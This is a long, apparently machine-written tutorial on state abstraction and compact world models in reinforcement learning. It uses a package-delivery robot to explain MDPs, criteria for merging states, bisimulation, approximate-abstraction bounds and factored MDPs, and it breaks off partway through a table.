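# How robots can learn what to model: selective attention, state abstraction and compact world models in reinforcement learning

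## Why a robot cannot model everything

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as possible. The agent acts, observes what follows, and adjusts its behaviour using a number that scores the outcome, without being shown the right action. A robot's camera and other sensors deliver far more information than any single task requires, so a robot that learns this way also needs a way to decide which parts of its surroundings to represent. Research on this problem goes by several names, including state abstraction, selective attention and world models.

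### The basic terms

Suppose a robot carries packages along an office corridor. At each step it can move forward, move back, pick up, put down or wait. It earns a reward of 1 for putting a package down at the recipient's desk and 0 otherwise. The corridor has a door that people open and close, but the robot cannot operate it.

The usual formal description of such a problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP. Konidaris (2019), in *On the necessity of abstraction*, defines an MDP as a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R, a transition function T and a discount factor γ. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, makes a reward now worth more than the same reward later. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and action.

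A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted sum of the rewards the agent can expect from there on: the next reward, plus γ times the one after, plus γ² times the one after that, and so on. For the best possible policy the values obey the Bellman equation:

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

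The value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted average value of the states that action may lead to.

For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and a delivery ends the run. A loaded robot at the desk can put the package down and earn a reward of 1, so that state has value 1. One step back, with an open door between the robot and the desk, the value is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If the door is closed and people open it with probability 0.2 at each step, the robot can only wait, and the equation becomes V = 0.9 × (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × V), which gives about 0.58. The closed door lowers the value by more than a third, although the robot cannot control it, while the song playing on the office radio has no effect on the value.

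Agents often store values for actions as well. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. In front of the open door, moving forward has a Q-value of 0.9 if the agent follows the best policy afterwards. If people also close an open door with probability 0.2, waiting has a Q-value of about 0.75. An agent with correct Q-values for the best policy needs nothing else to act well, because it can simply take the action with the highest Q-value.

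A robot starts out knowing neither T nor R. Model-free methods learn a policy without estimating either. Q-learning, the best-known of these, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every pair of state and action. After each step it moves Q(s, a) a little towards r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′), where r is the reward just received and s′ the state just reached. Model-based methods estimate T and R from experience and use those estimates to plan a policy. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, gives the usual reason for learning a model: model-free methods may need a great many interactions, and interactions with the real world are expensive.

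A world model is a learned predictor of what follows from the agent's actions. Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that a model of anything captures selected properties for some purpose, as a weather model captures the parts of atmospheric physics that matter for the forecast. The same applies to a world model, even though its name suggests completeness. Sensors usually show only part of the state (a robot cannot see a door around a corner), so the agent must act on a summary of its history. This setting is called a partially observable MDP.

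### Counting the robot's states

Suppose the robot's sensors report seven things.

| State variable | Values | What changes it | Matters for delivery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 10 | The robot | Yes |
| Package carried | 2 | The robot | Yes |
| Door open | 2 | People | Yes |
| Battery level | 3 | The robot | Yes |
| Wall colour | 4 | Nothing, during a delivery | No |
| Song on the radio | 10 | The radio station | No |
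| Vase intact | 2 | The robot, if it knocks the vase over | No |

A state is one combination of values for all seven, so there are 10 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 10 × 2 = 9,600 states. A full transition table needs a probability for every combination of state, action and next state, which for five actions comes to 9,600 × 5 × 9,600, or 460.8 million entries. If the robot keeps only position, package, door and battery, it has 120 states and a table of 72,000 entries. This cuts the number of states by a factor of 80 and the size of the table by a factor of 6,400.

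The robot loses no reward by using the small table for this task. The song and the colour of the walls do not affect the door, the battery or the reward. The table also leaves out the vase, because breaking it neither slows the robot nor incurs a penalty, although the vase's owner would want the robot to avoid breaking it.

In this example, whether the robot can control an object does not determine whether it needs to model it. The robot has to model the door even though it cannot move it, but its reward gives it no reason to keep track of the vase, which it can smash.

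Most of the 460.8 million entries are zero, since a robot cannot jump from one end of the corridor to the other. A programmer who knew this could store the table compactly, but a learner that starts without this knowledge has to discover from experience which entries are zero.

### What the surplus costs

The first constraint is the amount of data the robot needs. If it had to try each action in each state 20 times to get usable estimates, it would need 960,000 trials with all seven variables and 12,000 with four. At one trial a second, that would take about eleven days with seven variables and a little over three hours with four.

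In the worst case, the number of episodes an agent needs to learn a single task grows in proportion to the number of states. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026), a survey of worst-case results, reports that the number needed to come within ε of the best policy grows as |S||A|H³/ε², ignoring constants and logarithms. Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and H is the number of steps in an episode. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) studies an agent that explores without any reward and must afterwards be able to plan well for any reward it is given. The paper proves that the number of episodes this agent needs grows as |S|²|A|H³/ε², and that no method of exploring can do better in general.

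In the worst case, the three useless variables multiply the data the delivery robot needs by 80 if it learns one known task, and by 6,400 if it learns a model fit for every possible task. These rates describe the hardest environments with a given number of states, and a corridor is much easier. The difference still matters when choosing what to model, because preparing for every possible task makes the worst-case data requirement grow with the square of the number of states instead of in proportion to it.

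Computation grows with the table, because each pass of the Bellman equation over a full table touches every entry and the agent must make many passes. Each added variable multiplies the work. A lamp that can be on or off, for example, doubles the number of states and quadruples the table. If the robot has a camera that takes colour images of just 64 by 64 pixels, with 256 levels for each colour, the number of possible images has more than 29,000 digits. *The Value of Abstraction*, by Ho, Abel and colleagues, makes the same point about people. Planning a route through a forest as a sequence of leg rotations and arm swings would be intractable, so a hiker plans in terms of crossing the river and heading for the campsite.

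Modern agents use neural networks instead of a table of images. A network applies what it learns in one state to similar states, so the counts above overstate the difficulty. But a network has limited capacity, and its training affects how it uses that capacity. Many world models learn by reconstruction. The network compresses each camera image into a short vector, the latent state, and training rewards it for reproducing the whole image from that vector. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) calls this a "remember everything" incentive. A moving background fills many pixels, so training pushes the network to encode it whether or not it matters to the task.

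In *TaskSense*, Islam and Huber (2026) measured how much distracting backgrounds hurt DreamerV3, a widely used agent of this type. Its average score on six simulated tasks of balancing, running and hopping was 777 against plain backgrounds and 397 with frames of natural video behind the same simulated bodies. They picked a new frame at random at every step, which is harsher than an ordinary room with a television on. The loss varied widely between tasks. The score dropped from 977 to 966 for a two-legged walker that only had to stand up, and from 849 to 125 for a cart that had to swing up a pole. Irrelevant pixels can therefore greatly reduce an agent's performance even when its task has not changed, but these results don't show how much of the harm comes from wasted capacity and how much from other difficulties in training.

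Robots that follow written instructions have similar trouble with clutter. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026) tested five general-purpose robot policies in simulated rooms where the robot had to pick up a named object. Every policy's success rate was less than half as high with five or more other objects close to the target as with none. In a sample of 200 scenes, reaching for the wrong object accounted for nearly all of the decline. The researchers suspect the cause is the training data, in which crowded scenes are rare, so the problem may come as much from the policies' limited experience as from how they represent a scene.

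*LENS* (2026) comes closer to testing whether removing irrelevant objects from a policy's input helps. It took a policy that succeeded in 85% of simulated tabletop tasks and added extra copies of the target object, which cut success to 50%. When a vision-language model, a network trained on both images and text, chose objects to remove from what the policy saw, success rose to 69%. This recovered about half of the loss without changing the policy, but it relied on exact object outlines from the simulator, which a real robot would not have.

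### The case for problem-specific models

Konidaris argues that having a designer give each robot the right variables stops working once a robot has to do many different things. His example is AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess after about four hours of play against itself. It had no specialist chess knowledge, but people had supplied something just as valuable, the formulation of the problem. AlphaZero receives the board as an 8 by 8 array in which each square is empty or holds one of six kinds of piece in one of two colours, and its actions are the legal moves. This description contains everything relevant to chess and nothing else.

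A robot playing chess at a real board receives a high-resolution colour image and can act only by driving the motors in its joints. Konidaris shows three photographs of chessboards that look very different but hold the same position. The angle, the lighting, the style of the pieces and the number of joints in the arm all add complexity that comes from the robot and its viewpoint, not from chess. To play well, the robot has to turn the image into something like AlphaZero's array. Booking a flight or juggling would call for a different array, or none at all, and no designer can install every representation a robot might need beforehand. People did not evolve with them all either, since nothing like chess figures in the human past.

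A general agent needs rich senses and a flexible body to handle many tasks, but it can solve most of them only if its model of the task leaves out nearly everything it senses. Konidaris treats the agent's whole existence as one enormous Markov decision process (MDP), the "ego-MDP", whose reward changes with the task. From it, the agent must build a small MDP for each task, using two kinds of abstraction. State abstraction maps detailed states to fewer abstract ones, and action abstraction combines motor commands into skills such as opening a cupboard.

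Konidaris argues from examples and offers no proof. The obvious counterexample is deep networks, which have learned to play dozens of Atari games directly from pixels, with no hand-made description of any game. He answers that these networks do abstract. They process the image through many layers, and the policy depends only on the last one, so training favours a compact re-description of the image that suits the choice of actions. That seems right, but nobody chose the abstraction inside the network, and it may be a poor one, as the video backgrounds showed.

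A more serious challenge is a theorem that seems to imply that a competent general agent models everything. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that can achieve sequences of up to n subgoals, failing at most a fraction δ more often than the best possible agent. They prove that its policy alone determines every transition probability P of the environment to within √(2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ))). For an event with an even chance, the policy of an agent that handles 101 subgoals in a row with δ = 0.1 determines the probability to within 0.075. An observer could recover the whole transition function just by having the agent choose between goals.

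The proof, however, depends on the agent's goals being general. They range over all states of the environment, so for the delivery robot they would include states in which a particular song is playing. The theorem doesn't cover a robot with only one goal. It also doesn't cover worlds where some changes are permanent, such as a vase breaking, because the proof assumes that every state can be reached from every other. For agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, Richens and colleagues prove the opposite result: their policies need not contain any information about the transitions. How much of the world an agent must model therefore depends on how much it may be asked to do. This is compatible with Konidaris's argument, because a robot may hold broad knowledge and still need a narrow version of the problem to plan a delivery.

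*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two opposed views on whether larger networks will remove the limit on what a robot can model. The first, which Javed and Sutton named the big world hypothesis, is that in many problems the agent is, and always will be, orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. The second is that a single underlying function produces reality, and ever larger models will come ever closer to it. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalise the first view in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. They treat the agent as a computation that runs inside its environment, and prove that such an agent faces a partially observable problem with infinitely many states, however much capacity it has. This rules out a complete model of the world, but a network could still have more than enough capacity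 for a corridor, a radio and a vase, and the second view may well be right about capacity in small worlds. Even then, the robot's data would be limited, because a larger network does not give it more time in the corridor.

An agent also has to find the right variables without being told. Cutting 9,600 states to 120 was easy because the example's description included what affects delivery. A robot has to discover that the song is irrelevant, and if it does so by comparing deliveries under each of the ten songs, it needs much of the experience that ignoring the song was meant to save. The right variables also depend on the task, so a robot sent to switch off the radio needs different ones. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *World Models with Configurable Perception* that most existing world models process their images in the same way whatever the task.

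The second question is whether the people around the robot can in practice understand its model, and how far they can trust what they read in it. This is separate from whether the robot can use the model to deliver packages. A model that tracks the door and the battery but leaves out the vase is some evidence of what the robot's reward depends on, and 120 states are easier to look through than 9,600.

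## When two situations can be treated as one

The delivery robot's table shrank from 9,600 states to 120 because the robot stopped distinguishing states that differ only in the song, the wall colour or the vase. Researchers write such a state abstraction as a function φ that maps each detailed state s to an abstract state φ(s). The agent sees only φ(s), so it must act the same way in s₁ and s₂ if φ(s₁) = φ(s₂).

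An abstraction can ignore a variable in some situations and keep track of it in others. For example, it can ignore the door while the loaded robot is at the desk and keep track of it everywhere else. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) gives the example of an agent in a wide, empty hallway with the exit at the far end. Only the agent's distance from the exit matters, so it can treat all positions in the same row across the hallway as one state.

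To plan with abstract states, the agent needs rewards and transitions for them. Abel defines these as weighted averages. Every detailed state s in a group c gets a weight w(s), the weights in a group add up to 1, and

R(c, a) = Σ_{s in c} w(s) R(s, a)

T(c′ | c, a) = Σ_{s in c} w(s) Σ_{s′ in c′} T(s′ | s, a)

If the robot merges states that differ only in the song, the weights don't matter, because those states have the same rewards and the same chances of what comes next. Suppose instead that it merges the open-door and closed-door states one step from the desk, with equal weights. In the averaged model, moving forward reaches the desk half the time, so the merged state has a value of about 0.82. That is too low for the open door, where the true value is 0.9, and too high for the closed door, where it is 0.58.

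### Five criteria for merging

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) compares the merging rules that earlier researchers had used and sorts them into five types. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) restates the five types and the main theorems about them. The table lists the types from the finest, which merges the fewest states, to the coarsest. Planning is safe if the best policy for the abstract problem is also a best policy for the original one.

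| Symbol | What merged states must share | Planning | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ_model | Rewards, and chances of reaching each group, for every action | Safe | Converges to a best policy |
| φ_Qπ | Q-values of every action under every policy | Safe | Converges to a best policy |
| φ_Q* | Q-values of every action under the best policy | Safe | Converges to a best policy |
| φ_a* | The best action and its value | Safe | May not converge, but its preferred actions are optimal |
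| φ_π* | The best action | Can fail | Can settle on a worse policy |

Any merging that meets the condition in one row also meets the conditions in the rows below it, with one exception discussed shortly. The reverse is not true, as some small examples show.

Suppose every action in one state leads to a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, while every action in a second state always leads to a reward of 0.5. The two states have the same Q-values under every policy, so φ_Qπ can merge them. φ_model keeps them separate because their actions lead to different next states.

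Next, take two corridors that are identical except that beyond the desk there is a wall in one and a staircase in the other. One step before the desk, each action has the same Q-value in both corridors if the robot follows the best policy afterwards, so φ_Q* can merge those two states. The Q-values differ if the robot follows a policy that, at the desk, drives on half the time instead of putting the package down. Its value at the desk is then 0.91 with the wall, where it can try again, and 0.5 with the staircase, where a fall ends the run. φ_Qπ therefore does not merge the two states.

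φ_a* can merge some states that φ_Q* must keep separate. For a loaded robot at the desk, the best action is to put the package down, and its value is 1 whether the door behind the robot is open or closed. φ_a* can therefore merge the two cases, but φ_Q* cannot because the Q-value of moving back depends on the door. If the door is closed, the robot stays where it is and can deliver at the next step, which gives 0.9. If the door is open, the robot ends up on the far side of a door that may close, which gives about 0.75. This difference also explains why Q-learning may fail to converge under φ_a*. Its single estimate for moving back drifts between 0.75 and 0.9, depending on how often the door is open when the robot tries it. The estimate never reaches 1, so the robot still prefers to put the package down.

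φ_π* merges far more. Moving forward is a best action for the loaded robot everywhere short of the desk, even at a closed door, where it is no worse than waiting. The robot could make the delivery with just two abstract states, "at the desk" and "not there yet". In this corridor such drastic merging does no harm, but in general it can.

The exception concerns the step from φ_model to φ_Qπ. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, point out that states with the same model need not have the same Q-values under every policy, because a policy may act differently in the merged states. For example, a robot could deliver when one song is playing and drive away when another is. Under that policy, the song affects the value of moving towards the desk, even though it affects nothing in the corridor. The original ordering holds for policies that act the same way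 in merged states. The guarantees about best behaviour still hold because the song does not affect the optimal Q-values.

Walsh and colleagues use a small grid world to show how much the choice of criterion can matter. A state consists of the coordinates X and Y, a Colour and a Counter. Besides moving, the agent can raise the Counter, which always costs 1, or raise the Colour, which costs 1 plus the current Colour. φ_Q* drops the Counter but must keep the Colour, because the Colour changes the cost of an action, even though the best route never raises either variable. φ_a* drops both. If Colour and Counter each have 100 values, each grid square has 10,000 full states, 100 under φ_Q* and one under φ_a*. φ_π* also drops Y, but planning with X alone produces a worse policy.

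The convergence theorem for φ_Q* also has a use in robotics. *Learning Manipulation Skills Via Hierarchical Spatial Attention* (2019) describes a robot learner that looks at successively smaller regions of a scene, and proves that the learner's way of describing the scene is a φ_Q* abstraction, so the theorem applies to it. On a task with pegs and disks, a learner that used no abstraction quickly ran out of memory, so the experimenters could not compare the two.

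To check φ_Q* or φ_a* exactly, an agent needs the optimal values, and an agent that has those has already solved its task. Walsh and colleagues propose an algorithm that solves a sample of related tasks, records which variables matter in each, and keeps for a new task every variable that mattered in at least one of them. This works if the sample is large enough. If the sample is small or the new task is unusual, the algorithm may drop a variable that the new task needs.

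### Why a variable can matter for learning but not for acting

φ_π* is tempting because it merges the most and because its condition is so natural. If the robot can behave optimally without looking at a variable, why should it look? Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, turned this idea into a definition. A variable Y is policy irrelevant at a state s if one action is best in every state that agrees with s on all the other variables:

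there is an action a such that Q\*(s′, a) ≥ Q\*(s′, a′) for every such state s′ and every action a′

Here Q\* means the Q-values under the best policy. Jong and Stone then give an example where ignoring such a variable fails. It has four states, one for each combination of two variables, X and Y, that can be 0 or 1. The agent has two actions, drawn as a solid and a dashed arrow. The agent starts with X = 0, and its first action takes it to one of the two states with X = 1. Those two states differ only in Y but give very different rewards, so we can call them "rich" and "poor".

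| State | Solid action | Dashed action |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0, either value of Y | Reward 0, then the rich state | Reward 1, then the poor state |
| X = 1, rich | Reward 3, end | Reward 3, end |
| X = 1, poor | Reward 0, end | Reward 1, end |

Without discounting, the best total reward is 0 + 3 = 3. The agent takes the solid action first and reaches the rich state, where either action gives a reward of 3. Starting with the dashed action gives at most 1 + 1 = 2. One best policy is therefore "solid when X = 0, dashed when X = 1". This policy does not depend on Y, so Y is policy irrelevant in all four states.

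If the agent ignores Y while it learns, the rich and poor states become a single state with a value v between 1 and 3, depending on how often the agent has visited each. When X = 0, the solid action is worth 0 + v and the dashed action 1 + v, so the dashed action always looks better by 1. The agent settles on it and earns 2 instead of 3, however much it explores. Planning with the averaged model fails in the same way for any choice of weights.

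The agent makes a mistake at X = 0 because the two states at X = 1 have been merged. The dashed action is a best choice in both the rich and the poor state, so the agent doesn't need to know Y to act well there. But Y affects how good it is to be in that state, and the agent needs that information one step earlier. φ_a* would prevent the error because it requires merged states to have the same value as well as the same best action, and these two have values of 3 and 1.

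An abstraction may preserve enough distinctions to represent an optimal policy but too few to learn one. Jong and Stone credit this point to Andrew McCallum, who also developed the U-Tree algorithm for choosing what to observe. Abel's thesis similarly explains that an abstraction is useless if it cannot represent a good policy, but that a learner may fail to find a good policy even when one exists.

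As a remedy, Jong and Stone propose confining the merging to temporally extended actions, called options. An option consists of a set of states in which it can start, a policy to follow, and a probability of stopping in each state. Jong and Stone let an option start wherever Y appears irrelevant, and within it the agent learns a policy that ignores Y. The option stops when the agent leaves that region, and also with probability 0.01 at each step, in case the merging was a mistake. A higher-level learner keeps all the variables and chooses between the ordinary actions and the options.

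In the four-state example, an option that has learned to start with the dashed action would be worth 2 at X = 0. The higher-level learner still has the solid action, which it correctly values at 3 because it distinguishes rich from poor, so it learns not to use the option. A bad abstraction can therefore slow learning but cannot keep the agent from the best policy. However, the agent has more to learn, since it estimates the options' Q-values as well as all the ordinary ones.

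### Finding an irrelevant variable from experience

Jong and Stone tested their method on the Taxi task, a standard problem in which a taxi on a 5 by 5 grid must take a passenger from one of four marked places to another. The state consists of the taxi's row and column, the passenger's location (one of the four places or in the taxi) and the destination, which gives 5 × 5 × 5 × 4 = 500 states. The reward is −1 for each ordinary step, −10 for an illegal attempt to pick up or put down the passenger, and +20 for a delivery. A move goes sideways with probability 0.2. Once the passenger is aboard and the taxi starts moving, the destination changes with probability 0.3.

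A person can see that the destination is irrelevant until the passenger is in the taxi. A program that learns from experience has more difficulty detecting this, because learned Q-values are never exact. In the four-state example, both actions in the rich state are worth 3, but one run of Q-learning gave estimates of 3.00 and 2.60. If these estimates were exact, the solid action would be the only best one there, so the agent would need to know Y.

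The solution was to repeat the learning and use a statistical test. Jong and Stone ran Q-learning 25 times from scratch, each time for about 75,000 steps. For each state and each pair of actions, this gave 25 pairs of estimates. They compared the pairs with a Wilcoxon signed-ranks test, which measures whether the differences lean consistently to one side without assuming that they follow a bell curve. The result is a number p(s, a, a′), which is close to 0 when there is strong evidence that action a is worse than a′ in state s. They combined these numbers into one for each state:

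p = maxₐ min_{s′} min_{a′ ≠ a} p(s′, a, a′)

where s′ again ranges over the states that differ from s at most in the variable under test. A high p means that for at least one action there is no strong evidence against it in any of those states. Jong and Stone treated the variable as relevant if p was below 0.05. In the four-state example, p came to 0.367 and 0.731 for Y, and to 0.001 or less for X.

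In the Taxi task, with the passenger waiting at the upper-left landmark, the test found the destination irrelevant on every square. With the passenger in the taxi, it found the destination relevant (p at most 0.0005) everywhere except on four squares at the bottom, where the walls make driving north a best move whatever the destination. The program then tested the variables in the states it met on 20 trips and passed the results to a rule-learning algorithm. The resulting rules included the expected one, that the destination matters only when the passenger is in the taxi. They also included a wrong one, which treated the taxi's north–south position as irrelevant in the rightmost column with a passenger aboard, although a passenger who wants the upper-right landmark needs to go north and not left.

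Jong and Stone turned the rules into options and tested them on new 10-by-10 maps with random walls. The learner with these options reached an optimal policy much faster than ordinary Q-learning, on average over 25 runs, even though one of its rules was wrong. This is good evidence that the options speed up learning. But finding the rules had taken 25 × 75,000, or almost 1.9 million, steps on the small map, while the comparison on the larger maps covered only one million. The search is worthwhile mainly for an agent that will encounter many similar maps.

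The test will also label relevant variables irrelevant when it has too little data, because it treats a variable as irrelevant unless there is strong evidence that it matters. Jong and Stone describe another method that needs less data but much more computation. The program uses its data to estimate a range of plausible transition probabilities, draws many complete MDPs from that range, and solves each one.

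Testing one variable at a time can also mislead. Suppose two of the delivery robot's sensors both reported whether the door was open. The robot could ignore either one, but not both. Jong and Stone therefore test single variables first, then test a combination only if its parts have been found irrelevant.

Another experiment, in *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, tested a learner that splits a noisy version of the Taxi task into a hierarchy of subtasks. On average over 100 runs, this learner was slower than ordinary Q-learning when every subtask used all the variables. It was much faster when each subtask could ignore the variables it did not need, so the hierarchy helped by making it safe to leave variables out.

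### Bisimulation

The strictest of the five criteria, φ_model, is better known as bisimulation, a name that comes from the theory of concurrent processes. A grouping of states is a bisimulation if any two states s₁ and s₂ in the same group satisfy two conditions for every action a and every group c:

R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a)

Σ_{s′ in c} T(s′ | s₁, a) = Σ_{s′ in c} T(s′ | s₂, a)

The second condition compares the chances of landing in each group, regardless of the exact state within it. Two corridor states that differ only in the song satisfy this condition because their successors fall in the same groups, even though those successors will usually have different songs too.

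The definition uses the groups to decide what belongs in a group, so in practice an algorithm starts with a few large groups and splits them until the conditions hold. For the delivery robot, the first pass separates out the states where the loaded robot is at the desk, since they are the only ones where an action earns a reward. The next pass splits the remaining states by their chance of reaching that first group in one step, which separates the states just in front of the desk by whether the door is open. Later passes work backwards along the corridor, and no pass splits states by the song, the wall colour or the vase.

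Luo and colleagues describe a common special case in which one part of the state matters and the rest is noise. The noise changes by itself, whatever the agent does, and never affects the reward or the part that matters. They prove that bisimulation removes all such noise. The song is noise in this sense, but the vase isn't, because the robot can break it. Bisimulation still merges the broken and the intact vase.

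Bisimulation has two advantages over the coarser criteria. Someone who has the transition probabilities and rewards can compute it without solving the task, and the resulting model makes correct predictions about the groups. A model built on φ_Q* may not, because φ_Q* can merge the gamble between 1 and 0 with the certain 0.5. The model would then get the expected reward right but misdescribe what will happen in at least one of the two cases, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to learn about the corridor from the robot's model.

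The drawback of bisimulation is that it merges fewer states, because they must match for every action, including actions that no sensible policy would take. In the grid world of Walsh and colleagues, it has to keep the Colour, as φ_Q* does, because the Colour changes the reward for one useless action.

### Matching actions as well as states

Bisimulation also doesn't account for symmetry. If the desk is in the middle of a corridor with 11 positions and no door, a robot three steps to its left and a robot three steps to its right face mirror images of the same problem. Bisimulation treats these two states as different because moving right takes one robot towards the desk and the other away from it.

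An MDP homomorphism solves this by translating actions along with states. It consists of the function φ and, for each state s, a function g_s that turns the actions available in s into actions of the abstract MDP. The rewards and transitions have to match after the translation:

R(φ(s), g_s(a)) = R(s, a)

T(c | φ(s), g_s(a)) = Σ_{s′ in c} T(s′ | s, a)

In the symmetric corridor, g_s maps "right" to "towards the desk" for a robot on the left side and to "away from the desk" for a robot on the right side. The 11 positions become 6 distances, from 0 to 5. If g_s leaves every action unchanged, the definition reduces to bisimulation. Ravindran (2004), in *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, developed this framework from the older theory of finite-state machines and used it to shrink MDPs by exploiting their structure and symmetry. He also worked out partial and approximate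 versions, which matter in practice because real symmetry is seldom perfect, and even a door on one side of the desk would break the corridor's symmetry.

Later researchers have looked for weaker conditions. The equations above ensure that the abstract problem is itself an MDP, so the next abstract state depends only on the current one and the action. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) shows that near-optimal behaviour is sometimes guaranteed even when the abstract problem is not an MDP, and that an agent can merge many more states in such cases. *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) defines "homomorphic" differently, applying it to two Markov chains whose value functions are linearly related. It uses this definition to study when an optimal policy for the merged problem is also optimal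 in the original.

### States that are nearly alike

Exact criteria are fragile. If people open one door with probability 0.20 and another with probability 0.21, bisimulation treats waiting at the two doors as different situations. A robot that has to estimate such probabilities from experience will hardly ever find two that are equal. One way around this is to measure how different two states are instead of only recording whether they differ. The bisimulation metric, which Luo and colleagues set out, is the distance d that satisfies

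d(s₁, s₂) = maxₐ [ |R(s₁, a) − R(s₂, a)| + γ W(T(· | s₁, a), T(· | s₂, a)) ]

W is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions over next states. One distribution can be turned into the other by moving probability between states, and W is the smallest possible total when each amount moved is multiplied by the distance d between the states it moves between. The formula has d on both sides, as the Bellman equation does with the value function, and an algorithm can solve it by starting with all distances at 0 and applying the formula repeatedly.

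Suppose one state gives a reward of 0.50 at every step forever and another gives 0.51, whatever the robot does. With γ = 0.9, the distance d between them satisfies d = 0.01 + 0.9d, so d = 0.1. Their values are 5.0 and 5.1, which also differ by 0.1. In general, the optimal values of two states never differ by more than the distance between them, and states at distance 0 are exactly those that bisimulation can merge.

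Taking the maximum over actions makes this measure cautious, because a difference that appears only under a bad action still counts in full. A common alternative compares the states only under the agent's current policy. Luo and colleagues show that this can reintroduce noise. If two actions are equally good in the long run but give their rewards at different times, an optimal policy might use the song to choose between them, and the distance between two states that differ only in the song would no longer be 0. Several methods train neural networks to reproduce such distances.

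A distance does not by itself tell the robot how much reward it will lose by merging nearby states. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, prove limits on that loss for four kinds of approximate merging. The simplest is a relaxed φ_Q*, which merges two states only if the optimal Q-values of every action differ by at most ε. If the rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy for the abstract problem loses at most

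2ε / (1 − γ)²

compared with the true best policy, from any starting state.

The proof has three steps. First, errors of size ε add up over future steps with discounting, so the Q-values of the abstract problem are within ε + γε + γ²ε + …, or ε/(1 − γ), of the true ones. Second, the agent may overrate a poor action by that amount and underrate the best one by the same amount, so a single choice can lose 2ε/(1 − γ) in value. Third, the agent may make such a choice at every step, and summing the discounted losses multiplies this by another 1/(1 − γ).

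The two factors make the bound very loose when the discount factor is close to 1. The table shows the bound for ε = 0.01 next to the largest possible state value, 1/(1 − γ).

| Discount factor γ | Largest possible value | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 200 |

At a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is twice the largest possible loss, so it guarantees nothing. It is only informative at that discount factor if ε is below 0.005. The bound is even less useful for the delivery robot, which can earn at most 1 in a run, because a discount factor of 0.9 already gives a bound of 2.

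For approximate bisimulation, where rewards and group probabilities may differ by up to ε, the bound is 2ε(1 + γ(|S| − 1)) / (1 − γ)³. It includes the number of detailed states |S| because the error in the probabilities can recur for every group. With the robot's 9,600 states, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 173,000. It falls below the general maximum of 10 only if ε is smaller than one in a million.

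These are worst cases, and Abel and colleagues got much better results in their experiments, all of which used a discount factor of 0.95. In a Taxi task with 626 states, raising ε from 0.02 to 0.025 reduced the number of abstract states without any loss of value. For ε = 0.02, the bound would have allowed a loss of 16 out of a possible 20. Above 0.025, the value dropped sharply. Abel and colleagues attribute this to the taxi never reaching the goal, and so earning nothing, once the abstraction drops something it needs to complete its trip. In a random MDP with 100 states, the decline was gradual because many different policies were nearly as good as the best one. With ε = 0, the program could not merge any of that MDP's states, which shows why exact criteria are often of little use.

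In all these experiments, the program first solved the task and then merged states by comparing the correct Q-values. The results therefore show how much merging a task can tolerate, but not how a robot could find the right groups while it is still learning.

Approximate merging, unlike exact merging, can also produce groups that depend on the order in which the program considers the states. Suppose ε is 0.1 and three states have Q-values of 0.50, 0.58 and 0.66 for some action. The first two are close enough to merge, and so are the last two, but the first and third are not. Abel and colleagues had to randomise the order between runs for this reason. Abel's thesis describes a method that doesn't depend on the order. It divides the range of Q-values into intervals of fixed width and merges two states if, for every action, their Q-values fall in the same interval. However, two states with almost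 equal Q-values can end up on opposite sides of a boundary. The width of the intervals also has to be chosen, and one approach treats this choice as a compression problem, in which the agent balances the size of its description against the reward it loses.

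## Worlds described by separate variables

The previous section's criteria compare states, so a program that applies them directly has to list every state. The delivery robot's 9,600 states come from only seven variables, and most of them don't affect each other. If a robot knows which variables affect which others, it can work out what to ignore without listing any states.

### Factored decision problems

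A factored MDP is an MDP whose state is a list of variables, each depending on only a few others from one step to the next. Guestrin, Koller and colleagues (2011), in *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs*, write the transition probability as a product with one factor per variable:

T(x′ | x, a) = Πᵢ P(xᵢ′ | uᵢ, a)

Here x is the whole state, xᵢ′ is the next value of variable i, and uᵢ stands for the current values of its parents, the variables that directly influence it. Researchers draw this as a two-slice dynamic Bayesian network, with one column for the variables now, another for the same variables at the next step, and an arrow from each parent to each variable it influences. Each action can have its own network.

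Suppose that an empty battery stops the delivery robot's wheels but not its gripper, and that at each step beside the vase, the robot may knock it over. The next position then depends on the current position, the door and the battery, which have 10 × 2 × 3 = 60 combinations. Each combination needs a probability for each of the 10 possible next positions.

| Variable at the next step | Parents | Probabilities per action |
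|---|---|---|
| Position | Position, door, battery | 600 |
| Package carried | Package, position | 40 |
| Door open | Door | 4 |
| Battery level | Battery | 9 |
| Wall colour | Wall colour | 16 |
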